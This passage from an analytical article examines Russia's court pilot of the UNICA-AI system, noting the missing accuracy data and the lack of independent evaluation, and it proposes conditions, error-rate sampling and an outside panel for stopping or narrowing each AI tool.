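The only figure from the first stage is the 6,900 hours of transcribed audio that Российская газета reports. The published accounts give no error rate, number of hearings, comparison with courts outside the pilot, or count of the corrections secretaries made.

They also leave most of the software's functions unmeasured. Piter.TV reports that UNICA-AI, the system on trial in the ten regions, can also analyse parole applications, draft procedural documents, check evidence and recognise handwriting. The parole function deserves far more attention, since an error there could keep a person in prison. Officials have not said whether courts use it, or how often.

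The St Petersburg courts' satisfaction with the platform suggests that it does not slow secretaries down, because they would soon complain if it did. It is poor evidence of accuracy, however, since users can be satisfied with transcripts whose errors they have not noticed. Maxim Bykovskikh, an advocate quoted by Piter.TV, expects AI to make records as reliable as possible but wants people to check the transcripts carefully.

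More recent statements have added no results. Krasnov told the heads of regional courts on 1 December that the new technologies save time and effort, but РИА Новости quotes no figure for the savings.

Official accounts of the first stage do not mention an independent evaluation. There may be an unpublished one, but the known arrangements are internal. According to Vesti, the Supreme Court's AI centre is responsible for developing the projects and carrying them out. Kunev, its head, is a Supreme Court judge who used to run the information and analysis directorate of the Prosecutor General's Office. That experience is useful for building a large data system, but the centre would have an interest in judging its own product favourably.

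The Judicial Department could almost immediately publish how many objections to the record judges upheld per 1,000 records in criminal cases, with and without AI. Staff could count these from the case files, which already contain the parties' objections and the judge's rulings on them. The figure would be imperfect because the judge who signed the record also rules on the objections, but this is true of both groups, so the comparison would still be informative.

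### When to stop or narrow a tool

Before results arrive and anyone has a success to defend, the courts should set the conditions under which they would stop using each tool. Each tool needs its own conditions, since a fault in legal search is no reason to switch off transcription.

| Tool | Stop it if | Narrow it if |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Signed records contain testimony that nobody gave, and developers cannot find and fix the cause | Records for some speakers or courtrooms change the meaning more often than handmade ones; use it only for the others |
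| Analysis of case files | Judges using it miss more planted contradictions than judges who read the file without it | Summaries omit arguments but alerts work; keep the alerts |
| Legal search | Invented or overturned rulings keep getting past the automatic checks | It fails in one field, such as tax law; remove that field |
| Drafting | False citations or unanswered arguments reach signed rulings more often than in courts without it | Judges tend to rule for whichever side the draft favours; keep payment orders and summonses |

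Any tool affected by an event such as a leak of case files, an untested change to the model, or the loss of the logs needed to trace mistakes should be suspended, however accurate it is. Parole analysis should not be used in real cases until it has passed a separate test.

Finding no serious errors in a small sample also doesn't show that they are rare. If reviewers check 300 records and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To be reasonably sure it is below 1 in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 records and find none. Russian courts decided over 34 million cases in 2025, according to the country's Supreme Court, so even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean serious errors in about 34,000 cases nationwide.

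Switching a tool off does not correct the rulings it has already affected. The court would have to use the logs to find those cases and inform the parties, some of whom would have missed the deadline to appeal. Russian procedural codes allow courts to reopen a case because of newly discovered circumstances, but it is uncertain whether judges would accept a software fault as such a circumstance. The Supreme Court could settle that question in an explanation before the tools reach every court.

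Someone also needs the authority to stop a tool. Kunev's centre has to deliver the project, and court chairmen may have to show that their judges use it, so both have reasons to wait for more evidence before stopping a tool. A small panel of judges, advocates and engineers from outside the centre could suspend a tool as soon as it met a published condition for suspension. The centre would have to show that it had fixed the fault before courts used the tool again.
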